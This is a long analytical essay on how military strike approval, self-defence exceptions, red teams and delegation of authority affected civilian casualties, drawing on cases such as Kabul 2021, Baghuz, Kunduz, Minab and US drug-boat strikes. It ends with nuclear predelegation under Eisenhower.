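Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and presented his findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. After the staff linked the car to the plot early in the day, Ahmadi's ordinary errands looked suspicious to them, and containers of water looked like explosives. Said told reporters that the cell had never tracked the right Corolla.

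The bias continued after the strike. Officials first cited a second explosion in the courtyard as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, though McKenzie later said a gas tank was a more likely cause. Said also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for it.

Said made three recommendations. Strike cells should adopt procedures against confirmation bias, such as a "red team" whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. Those involved in a strike should share more of what they know while it is under way. And the military should review how cells check for civilians before firing. McKenzie and another four-star general recommended no punishments, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation.

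### Why more signatures add little

In both cases, several people handled the target before the strike. At Minab, many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, according to The New York Times, and CENTCOM officers were supposed to check what the DIA sent them. But a later approver usually starts from an earlier person's conclusion. An analyst labels a building as naval, a planner chooses an aimpoint on a naval building, and a lawyer considers whether forces may attack a naval building. Each may do the job well. Just Security observes that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the mistake.

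The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens, went wrong in the same way. The CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that databases that should have revealed the embassy still listed it at an earlier address. Staff did check the target, but a separate error in the check happened to hide the first mistake.

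A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that the evidence of a mistake reaches the file, and *p* the chance that a reviewer who has the evidence overlooks it. If *n* reviewers work separately, the chance that at least one of them catches the mistake is:

*q* × (1 − *p*ⁿ)

Suppose the evidence that would expose a mistake reaches the file in one case out of ten, and each reviewer overlooks it a fifth of the time. One reviewer then catches 8% of mistakes, five catch just under 10%, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 10%. If the evidence reached the file half the time, a single reviewer would catch 40%. These figures are invented, but the 2019 note in Minab was this kind of missing evidence, and adding reviewers would not have put it in the file.

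The formula makes review look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that reviewers don't influence one another. In Kabul, the evidence was on the screen, but people who shared one theory about the car misread it together. Something similar may have happened at Minab. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. An image from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. If that is right, people accepted a label that called the site a naval facility even though the picture showed a school, and the age of the imagery was not the main problem. Semafor's sources describe the visible changes as subtle, which is hard to reconcile with a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

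People may also check less carefully when they know others have signed. An approver who sees that a lawyer and an analyst have signed a file can reasonably assume the basic facts are settled, while the analyst may assume someone will check them again before a strike. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can make this worse when software assembled the file.

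Commanders cannot rely on inherited conclusions without limit, because the law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that American forces clearly had not taken all feasible precautions at Minab. Just Security also finds the strike hard to reconcile with that duty, since the target was a fixed site and its civilian use was visible in commercial images. It is more doubtful about war crimes charges against commanders, which would require intent, or at least evidence that they had specific warning of the misclassification. The alerts that CNN's sources describe were probably not specific enough, because they warned that intelligence was old but did not identify the building as a school.

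### Would a separate team have caught the errors?

One remedy is to have the target checked by people who had no part in choosing it. This would very probably have worked at Minab, where a separate analyst with a recent image and an internet connection could have found the school in minutes. CNN reported that an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

A fresh check of each target was probably feasible, though the usual objection is that there were too many. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 on the first day. At two hours per check, which seems generous for a fixed building, fifty analysts could have finished in a forty-hour week. The United States had also been developing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades. Planners did add hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and analysts were already stretched. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had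 led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. But analysts could have checked the fixed sites nearest to houses and schools first, and the Pentagon had been building up its civilian-harm staff before cutting it.

A separate team would have needed a way to put its finding into the file that commanders use and the power to hold up the strike, both of which the 2019 analyst lacked. Without that power, the team's doubts would have been one more warning for commanders to bypass. The team would also have had to form its own view of the building before seeing the DIA's label, or it might have inherited the error like everyone else.

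The case is weaker for Kabul. The red team that Said proposed for the strike cell might have asked how anyone knew this was the right Corolla in a city full of them, or suggested that the containers held water. But it would have had the same video and intelligence reports, so it could have challenged the interpretation of the evidence but not supplied the missing facts. Reporters later used interviews and security-camera footage to work out what Ahmadi had been doing that day, which took them nearly two weeks.

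Another agency may have seen what the cell missed. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned, seconds before the missile hit, of civilians at the site, possibly including children. If so, a fresh look caught the error, but too late to prevent the strike. For a fresh look to help, the commander would have had to hold fire and wait for an answer while believing that the car was about to carry a bomb to the airport.

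## Exceptions for self-defence and urgency

The commander who fired on the car in Kabul did not need a superior's permission, because the rules on self-defence left the decision to the officer facing the threat. Every system of approval tiers has a similar exception. A platoon under machine-gun fire may have seconds to act, and making it wait for a distant headquarters would get people killed. Soldiers would probably break such a rule. The weakness of these exceptions is that the person who wants to use one usually also decides whether it applies.

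### The American wording

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their 2015 instruction on collateral damage that the estimation method "does not limit a commander's inherent right of self-defense". Under the same clause, the force used should not exceed what a decisive response requires. But a commander acting in self-defence may fire before anyone has produced an estimate, in which case there is no number to compare with a casualty cut-off.

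The waiver for places on the no-strike list likewise applies when troops are taking fire, or when intelligence has confirmed military use and "the need to strike is time sensitive". The defense secretary can withdraw the waiver for a particular operation.

Other people can often confirm incoming fire by radio or on video. Urgency is harder to confirm because it is a forecast that the opportunity will pass, or the harm will occur, before a request for approval is answered. If the forecast is right, there is no time to check it.

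### Hostile act and hostile intent

American forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the troops or people they are protecting. The military defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, according to Michigan Public (2020). Rules of engagement need to cover hostile intent because troops who wait for a hostile act may be too late to defend themselves, as when a truck bomb is speeding towards a checkpoint and the first use of force is the explosion.

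The scope of the exception depends mostly on how "imminent" is defined. If it means within seconds, the exception covers a man aiming a rifle. If it means soon, the exception may also cover a man loading rifles into a car, or a driver who might be on the way to collect them. The exception is broader still when it includes defending allies, because a threat to any allied unit along a front can then justify a strike.

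Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the definition "too vague and subjective" and "dangerously broad". Experts have also criticised American forces for treating civilians' ordinary reactions to warning shots as hostile intent. A frightened driver may speed up after a warning shot, just as an attacker might. The label also matters after a shooting. In a case that Michigan Public reported, the military held that a condolence payment was not appropriate where someone had shown hostile intent.

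### Talon Anvil

During the war against the Islamic State, a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil chose most of the coalition's targets in Syria. It had about 20 people, most of them from Delta Force, the Army's elite commando unit. The highest-ranking enlisted soldier on shift could order a strike, according to The Week's summary of New York Times reporting.

In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, explained how the self-defence label spread. Under the ordinary procedure, staff had to watch a target for a set time and look for civilians. A target engagement authority then decided, sometimes with a lawyer in the next seat. That officer answered "no" or "wait" more often than the cell liked. A self-defence strike required none of these steps, so the cell began to describe the vast majority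 of its strikes that way, including some far behind the front lines.

By late 2018, Task Force 9, the special operations unit in charge of American ground operations in Syria, was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). The task force mostly advised local allies, and its own soldiers were usually well behind the front. A former officer said that it interpreted the rules broadly. Under such an interpretation, a self-defence strike could sometimes target a car driving miles from friendly forces.

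The 80% does not prove abuse. Local allies were fighting on the ground, and troops in daily contact with an enemy need defensive strikes, so the share might have been high even if the task force had used the self-defence exception honestly. The evidence against the task force is that some targets were far from anyone they could have threatened, and that many people inside the system objected.

Some pilots refused to drop weapons because they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable. Intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure telephone. CIA officers complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about roughly ten incidents, alleging that the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. The inspector general's report is secret, but a former task force officer told The New York Times that it found all the strikes legal. None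 of these people could overrule the cell. A pilot could refuse to drop a bomb, but could not reject the claim of self-defence and send the request back through the ordinary procedure.

### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

In March 2019 a military task force logged an air strike beside the Syrian town of Baghuz as self-defence. The coalition had surrounded the last Islamic State fighters in Syria, along with many of their families, in a camp there. According to CENTCOM, the fighters counterattacked before dawn, and at about 10 a.m. Syrian allies reported that they were close to being overrun and asked for an air strike. A special forces officer studied standard-definition drone video, saw no civilians and gave the order. An F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb. Five minutes later, after ground forces saw people fleeing the blast, it dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors.

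A second drone, with a high-definition camera, was filming the same ground for the air operations centre in Qatar. The New York Times reported that the drone's video showed a crowd of women and children, and two or three men with rifles who did not appear to be fighting. The task force worked in such secrecy that the staff in Qatar did not know a strike was coming. CENTCOM says the task force did not know the high-definition drone was there. An analyst typed, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." According to an initial assessment, about 70 people died.

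Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. He also warned that the task force seemed to be adding details to the strike log that would justify the self-defence claim. When his superiors did not open an investigation, Korsak went to the inspector general's office. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, found two versions of the casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that there might have been a violation of the law of war. Someone had removed that opinion from the other version. Tate says he lost his job for pressing the case, but the office disputes his account.

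After the newspaper published its findings, the defense secretary asked General Michael Garrett to review the strike. In the U.S. Army's *Executive Summary* (2022), Garrett accepted that civilians were within the blast radius and that the commander relied on data that was "not fully accurate". He also found that both the first review and the formal investigation had missed their deadlines, and that officials had never completed the steps needed to include the incident in reports to Congress.

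Garrett rejected the more serious charges. He concluded that the commander had validated a hostile act or intent, had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians, and had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war. He found no evidence of concealment. He also denied that there was an inherent conflict in how the military investigates such cases, although the only assessment made straight after the strike came from the unit that had ordered it.

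The casualty count also changed. In 2021 CENTCOM said the strikes had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not determine the status of the other 60. By May 2022 the Pentagon counted 52 enemies killed, all but one of them adult men, and still four civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch objected to an "overly elastic definition of combatants" and a lack of information from witnesses. Shiel's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* notes that the public version of the review is two pages long.

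Garrett may well be right that the commander acted honestly on poor information. That settles whether to punish the commander, but not whether the people bombed were attacking anyone. The published summary does not explain how Garrett reconciled his findings with what the staff in Qatar saw.

### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The gunship crew that attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was also supporting allies on the ground, Afghan troops working with American special forces. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* records that the crew mistook the hospital for the intended target, a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran the hospital, had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its no-strike database, but the crew could not readily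 access it during the flight.

Urgency does little to excuse the missed check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* reports that the crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes before it opened fire. Someone with the list could have checked the coordinates in a fraction of that time.

The attack also took a long time to stop. The crew began firing at 2:08 a.m., and from about 2:19 the charity's staff were telling American officials that the hospital was under attack. Their warning passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground halted the strike at about 2:38. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

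General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. He disciplined a dozen people and ordered more training on those rules and on who had authority to do what, which over 9,000 personnel received. The training suggests that he thought people had been confused about authority as well as about the building. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reports that aircraft now also carry the no-strike database on board. This is a good fix because it keeps the exception and makes the check fast enough to do in a hurry. It would not have saved the family in Kabul, because they were at an ordinary home, which a no-strike database would not list.

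### How an exception absorbs the rule

If a strike cell can skip a senior officer's approval just by declaring self-defence, the approval rule binds only the requests that the cell is willing to have reviewed. The cell gains most from declaring self-defence when the officer is likely to refuse, so doubtful requests are the first to stop reaching the officer. The system then looks healthy to headquarters, because most of the requests the officer sees are sound and few are refused.

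This can happen without anyone lying, because people who spend whole shifts searching screens for an enemy can sincerely see hostile intent in a passing car, and each unchallenged strike makes the next one seem normal. Members of Talon Anvil rotated out after about three months, Philipps told Fresh Air, and newcomers learned on the job what was too aggressive. If most strikes already carried the label when newcomers arrived, they had little reason to think it was meant for emergencies.

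Soldiers also hold back out of conscience, respect for the law and fear of prosecution, but these restraints may have been weak in Talon Anvil, an unusually secret unit. Its record shows the danger clearly but is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary battalion, with more outsiders watching, would develop the same problem.

### Four remedies

A narrower definition of hostile intent would help in borderline cases. If it required a weapon within range of friendly troops, or an attack likely within minutes, a car miles away would not qualify. More soldiers might die, however, because attackers can hide their weapons until the last moment. The dispute over Baghuz is about whether the people in the video were part of an armed attack on allied troops, and such an attack would meet almost any definition. A narrower definition does little if the person applying it has a bad camera and nobody else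 checks the video.

Review after the event can use facts that were unavailable at the time, but it has a weak record. Philipps described a March 2017 strike on a building in the Syrian village of Karama, where the drone team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported it immediately. When reporters later gave CENTCOM the date and place, it replied that no such strike had happened. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) found that investigators usually treated each incident separately, and that even the people involved often never saw the results. It also cites a Joint Staff review in which outside sources accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Reviewers who rely on the military's own reports would miss much of the harm.

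Reviewers also tend to ask whether the commander acted reasonably given what the commander knew. That test is fair for deciding whether to punish someone, but it is the wrong way to measure how often the exception is used wrongly, because even a long run of honest mistakes would pass it.

Counting how often units use the exception takes little effort and can expose a pattern that no single investigation would. A headquarters that saw the self-defence share reach 80% in a force working mostly behind the lines would have had good reason to ask why. Outsiders can also do some of this counting when commands publicly label strikes as self-defence. For example, Airwars quotes U.S. Africa Command's announcement of a "collective self-defense airstrike" in Somalia in April 2025.

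But a count helps only if somebody has to act on it. Larry Lewis, in a 2018 review for the Pentagon, found that the proportion of civilian casualties had risen every year that Talon Anvil operated in Syria, to about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Philipps found no sign that the rate fell afterwards. A count also depends on the log, and Korsak suspected that people were editing the log. The count would be harder to manipulate if it used data that the requesting unit does not enter itself, such as the distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops and the time between first sighting and firing, which would have stood out at Kunduz, where it was 68 minutes.

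The remaining remedy is a second person who can rule that a strike is not self-defence, which would send it back to the ordinary approver. This person would not need the power to forbid the strike. When troops were already taking fire, the strike could go ahead unless the second person objected at once. When the claim rested on intent alone, the cell would have to wait for the second person to agree that it was self-defence. Waiting would take time, but in Kabul the cell had followed the car for about eight hours, and at Kunduz the crew had more than an hour.

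The second person would also need a separate view of the target. At Baghuz, that person would have been an officer in Qatar, who would have needed clearance to know about the strike, a way to contact the task force, and the authority to reject the strike before the first bomb fell.

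## What happened when approval moved up or down the chain of command

Requiring a more senior person to approve a strike is supposed to reduce civilian deaths. On this basis, the UN adviser Bagshaw recommends in *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons* that armies require approval from a higher level of command to use explosive weapons in populated areas. Since 2009, the United States and Israel have changed their strike rules often enough to test this idea against casualty figures.

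Each change is a natural experiment, a comparison that events set up rather than researchers, and none of them is clean. Governments often loosen the rules when the fighting gets harder, which would raise the death toll anyway. It helps to split the toll in two:

Civilian deaths = weapons used × deaths per weapon

Stricter approval could lower the number of weapons used or the number of deaths per weapon. If only the number of weapons falls, approvers are limiting the bombing as a whole. If deaths per weapon fall, somebody may be choosing targets more carefully. Usable counts of both deaths and weapons exist for three changes in approval level. The death counts come from the UN mission in Afghanistan and, for Iraq and Syria, from Airwars' lowest estimates. The weapon counts come from the American air headquarters for the region.

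| Change | Weapons released | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, stricter rules (2008 to 2010) | about 5,050 to 5,100 | 552 to 171 | 11 to 3 |
| Afghanistan, looser rules (2016 to 2019) | about 1,340 to 7,420 | 127 to 546 | 9 to 7 |
| Iraq and Syria, approval moved down (2016 to 2017) | about 30,700 to 39,600 | about 1,240 to 3,920 | 4 to 10 |

Trends in such counts can mislead. McNerney and colleagues found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially when a strike hits a building, and that the American military demanded more proof of a civilian casualty than its stated standard required. The Afghan figures are the most trustworthy of the three because UN staff in the country investigated incidents throughout.

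### Afghanistan in 2009

War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* attributes 828 civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008 to international forces, although the UN's figure of 828 also includes deaths caused by Afghan government forces. Commanders had already issued directives to protect civilians, evidently with little success. In May 2009, an air raid on the village of Garani killed at least 26 civilians during a long firefight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that CENTCOM's investigators found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first when troops faced no direct or imminent threat.

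Stanley McChrystal took command in June and issued a new directive within weeks. It told commanders to limit close air support (air strikes on enemies near friendly troops) against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. The U.S. Air Force reported that the directive allowed the bombing of residential compounds only under very limited conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the aim was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

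McChrystal had stopped approving raids himself in Iraq, and the directive did not reverse that practice. It changed the conditions for dropping a bomb much more than the rank of the person who approved it. The Afghan figures are therefore evidence more about strict rules than about senior approval.

These figures are good evidence about rules. Aircraft released about as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008, yet deaths from air strikes fell by more than two thirds. A quieter war cannot explain the drop, because President Obama had sent tens of thousands more troops and the war as a whole was killing more civilians. But extra troops also give commanders alternatives to bombing, such as surrounding a house and waiting, and surveillance was improving. The directive probably caused a large part of the fall, though nobody can say exactly how much.

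Restraint may also have had a military benefit. In a 2010 working paper, Luke Condra and three co-authors estimated that an average incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to six more violent incidents in the district over the next six weeks. In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), two of them, Felter and Shapiro, made a wider case for what soldiers called "courageous restraint".

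The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reports concerns that the directive also led some troops to avoid calling in aircraft even when it was appropriate, which McChrystal may not have intended. His successor, General David Petraeus, kept most of the policy in 2010 but, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*, barred subordinate commanders from making it stricter without his approval. Officers at each level have a reason to add a margin of safety to the order from above, so a rule can be much stricter by the time it reaches a platoon.

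### Afghanistan after 2017

In October 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that American aircraft no longer had to wait until the Taliban were close to friendly forces before attacking. Neta Crawford, a political scientist with the Costs of War project, estimated that international air strikes killed 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. She blamed the increase on the looser rules and the heavier bombing that went with them.

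Deaths per weapon fell slightly over the same years, so the whole increase came from dropping more bombs. The rule change may still have contributed, since its purpose was to let aircraft attack more often, but this is not evidence that officers became more careless about each strike. Washington was also trying to bomb the Taliban into negotiating, and might have found a way to escalate under the old rules. When the two sides signed a deal in February 2020, the bombing nearly stopped, and so did most of these deaths.

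### Iraq and Syria

The campaign against the Islamic State is a more direct test because approval moved down the chain of command. At first, the head of CENTCOM decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the task force commander or a deputy could later make that decision. A Pentagon spokesman said this made the coalition "faster and more agile" without lowering its standards.

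The limits on expected deaths rose at about the same time. Six defence officials told Military Times about a sliding scale, under which the acceptable number of civilian casualties depended on the target's value and location. The military had previously accepted civilian casualties only in very limited cases, but it now permitted up to 10 in several areas. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

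Official casualty figures can't show the effect of this change. By spring 2016, after more than 40,000 bombs, the military had acknowledged killing or wounding 26 civilians. A senior official who received daily briefings on the war told Military Times that the true toll was virtually certain to be higher. The bombing intensified, to a record 3,227 bombs in November 2015, but Defense Secretary Ash Carter had just adopted a more aggressive strategy that included retaking Ramadi and attacking the group's oil and cash.

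In December 2016 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the new task force commander, moved some decisions down again, letting officers nearer the front approve certain strikes without going through Baghdad. In 2017 the number of weapons used rose by under a third, but Airwars' lowest estimate of civilian deaths roughly tripled. Deaths per weapon more than doubled, as one would expect if less senior approvers were less careful.

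One would also expect a higher civilian toll because of where the fighting took place. In 2017 the coalition was bombing the old quarters of Mosul and the centre of Raqqa, where fighters and trapped families shared buildings. The strike in Mosul al-Jadida came in these months, and the approver's rank was not the problem there. Separating the effect of delegation from that of location would require comparing strikes approved at different levels in the same city and month. The military has never published such data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study of civilian casualties from 2015 to 2017, but none of the six tasks listed in the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) mentions approval levels. The inference that delegation raised the toll is plausible but weak.

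### Strikes outside war zones

For drone strikes in places such as Yemen and Somalia, Washington has moved approval four times:

- **2013.** President Obama required officials from several departments to review each proposed target, with the president deciding if they disagreed. There had to be near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.
- **2017.** President Trump let commanders choose targets within an approved plan for each country, and widened the targets to include ordinary fighters.
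- **2022.** President Biden required the president's personal approval before forces could target a named person.
- **2025.** Trump's administration returned the decision to commanders.

The number of strikes followed these changes fairly closely. U.S. Africa Command announced 35 in Somalia in 2017 and 63 in 2019. There were about ten in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The Intercept (2025) reports that both attacks and reports of civilian casualties rose sharply in Somalia and Yemen after the first loosening. The trend reversed each time the policy did, which makes this better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But the policy changed with the president, and presidents also differed in their willingness to fight these wars. Biden's rules also exempted strikes in defence of partner forces, which made up most of the strikes in Somalia, so even the years with few strikes are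 weak evidence about the effect of presidential review.

Official counts of the dead arrive too late to help much. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), adds a teenager to the death toll of an April 2018 strike in Somalia. Africa Command had already acknowledged two other deaths and reopened the case only after civil society groups sent it information.

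For 2025 the department counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen that April. One hit the port of Ras Isa and killed 80 people. Another hit a migrant detention centre near Saada. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured in the Saada strike, but the text beneath it reverses the two numbers. If the text is right, 132 civilians were killed that year. At the time of the report, CENTCOM was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen and had interviewed no witnesses for the three it confirmed.

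Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in the Yemen campaign, which lasted less than two months. That is close to its total for the previous 23 years of American strikes there. Approval rules had been loosened only weeks earlier, but the size and type of the campaign probably account for much of the higher rate of civilian deaths. It was a war against a movement with ports and missile sites, whereas most earlier strikes had been attempts to kill individual militants.

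### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

Hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli high command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that could each endanger up to 20 civilians, The New York Times reported in December 2024. In earlier wars, officers usually had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. The order also covered strikes on ordinary fighters at home, whom Israel had not previously treated as priority targets.

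A second order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials told the newspaper that the order was a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, said mid-ranking officers could have read the limit as a quota they had to reach. The high command dropped the daily limit two days later, which left no cap on the total.

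Israel then fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in seven weeks. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in that time, without separating civilians from fighters. In the 2014 war, which also lasted seven weeks, the UN counted 2,251 Palestinian dead, about two thirds of them civilians.

The order very likely contributed. It took effect at once and permitted strikes that officers would previously have had to refer upward or abandon. But the limit on expected deaths, the rank needed to approve a strike and the list of targets all changed on the same day, so no one can isolate the effect of rank. Israel also invaded on the ground, and its staff often estimated how many people were in a building from a crude model based on phone use. If those estimates were too low, a limit of 20 allowed strikes that endangered far more people. The Israeli military accepts that its rules changed but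 says its forces followed the law in unprecedented conditions against an enemy hiding among civilians.

In November Israel halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. This change is hard to use as a second experiment because the ground invasion was already under way and the rate of bombing was about to fall.

### Cutting the staff who inform approvers

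An approver of any rank depends on people who know where the civilians are. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Pentagon began a civilian protection programme under Mattis, after newspaper reporting on air strikes in Iraq, and expanded it in 2022. The expanded programme placed specialists in the regional commands, some of whom acted as a red team for proposed strikes.

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to shrink the civilian-protection programme or abolish it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that none of them wanted to abolish it. Nine chose the mildest of three options, which would still have cut 65% of the staff. Two rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. CENTCOM argued that losing its 16 specialists would make American strikes less efficient by increasing the risk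 of misidentifying targets. Hegseth cut the programme anyway, from just under 200 people to about two dozen. CENTCOM, which had said it needed at least nine specialists, had one when it entered the Iran war.

Hegseth wanted to free these officers from restraint, and they had good reason to value speed. Their objection is therefore fairly strong evidence that the specialists were useful, though it reflects the officers' opinion and doesn't show that the specialists saved lives.

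Slow hiring and poor guidance held the programme back even before the cuts, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. The Army then stopped paying for instructors to train red teams, and by the plan's September deadline the department had fully met none of the objectives. Officials told Turse that the nine remaining staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's research and training hub, may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

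Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties. They cite CNN's sources, who thought short staffing probably contributed to the Minab strike. This is believable, because the specialists' job was close to checking what a building is now used for. But the cuts coincided with looser approval and two large bombing campaigns, so casualty totals cannot show how much the staffing mattered.

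The Pentagon may now reverse part of the decision. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed a programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders endorsed it. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the proposal was still under consideration at the end of August. The whole programme had cost about $80 million a year.

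### Boat strikes and the limits of seniority

Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The first strike involved people at least as senior as those in any strike in the earlier sections. Trump announced that he had ordered it, and Hegseth said he watched it live. It killed nine people. Admiral Frank Bradley then ordered a second attack, on the wreck, which killed the two survivors.

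*US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) counts the strike on 30 November 2026 as the 73rd the government has disclosed. *U.S. Caribbean Boat Strike Kills Two as Toll Nears 250* (Williams, 2026) puts the death toll at no fewer than 248 after another strike on 5 December. U.S. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, said intelligence had confirmed the 30 November boat was trafficking drugs, but it did not name the dead or give their nationality. The military has published little evidence for such claims, and many legal experts regard the strikes as unlawful killings because carrying drugs does not make someone a combatant. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that its lawyers approved the campaign.

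Senior approval did little to restrain the strikes on drug boats because the people at the top wanted them. Sending a request upward makes refusal more likely only if the senior person has a reason to refuse, such as a wider view of the war or a fear of political damage. A president who has promised to destroy drug boats has a reason to approve, and subordinates who might have objected receive the decision as an order.

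A threshold based on civilian deaths doesn't help either, because the government treats everyone aboard as a "narco-terrorist" and so expects zero civilian casualties however many people are on the boat. The official casualty report for 2025 accordingly lists no civilians killed by Southern Command. High-level approval made it clear who was responsible for the campaign, which has some value, but it didn't put the decisions before anyone inclined to say no.

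### The cost of waiting

Commanders who want authority moved down argue that delay also kills. On 8 September 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive, Taliban fighters ambushed Afghan soldiers and their American advisers at Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border. Officers at a nearby base refused repeated requests for artillery, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans and a number of Afghans died. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the base. The directive allowed fire to save troops who had no other option, so the officers were stricter than McChrystal had asked. This partly supports the commanders' argument, because strict rules predictably frighten subordinates.

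Targets also escape or keep operating. A retired officer told Military Times that soon after the bombing of Syria began in 2014, the Americans had located seven buildings in Raqqa that the Islamic State used as headquarters, but left them standing because civilians lived too close. Some of the harm from that restraint fell on people who lived under the group in the following years.

Nobody can count the victims of a refused strike the way investigators count bodies under a bombed house, and this biases the debate. The commanders may be right in more cases than the evidence can show. But their argument is about troops under fire and moving targets. It is weak for a fixed building such as the Minab school, where another day of checking would have done almost no harm, and it gives no reason to raise the number of civilians an officer is allowed to endanger.

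The task force in Iraq partly solved this problem with short-lived permissions for a single city block. A senior commander considered the risk once, and officers could then strike quickly inside the block until the permission expired. The weakness is that the commander decided before anyone knew which house the fighters would be in or who else would be there.

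## Authority given in advance to officers and to machines

Authority given in advance is permission to act when stated conditions arise. The block-by-block permissions in Iraq were a mild form of it. The giver decides once for a class of future cases and is absent when one arises. Ordinary delegation also moves release authority down, but the person who receives it judges each case. The officer in Erbil, for example, weighed requests one at a time and could refer a hard one upward. Someone who holds authority in advance mostly has to recognise that the stated conditions have arrived.

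Delegation and advance authority overlap. The generals who received standing orders after 11 September 2001, for example, were still supposed to call the president if there was time. But the two tend to fail differently. Delegation fails when a junior officer judges badly, while advance authority can fail even if the person who gave it judged well, because a case may look like the one that person had in mind but actually be different. When a machine holds the authority, its software applies the conditions as written, however strange the situation.

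### Eisenhower's authorisations

According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, while the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send nuclear orders from the president to the forces. If only the president could release nuclear weapons, an attack that destroyed Washington might prevent retaliation. President Eisenhower therefore authorised senior commanders in advance to release them, which nuclear specialists call "predelegation".

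Advance authority to use nuclear weapons came in stages under Eisenhower. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking American territory. In May 1957 he approved wider guidelines, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made the first of these papers public.

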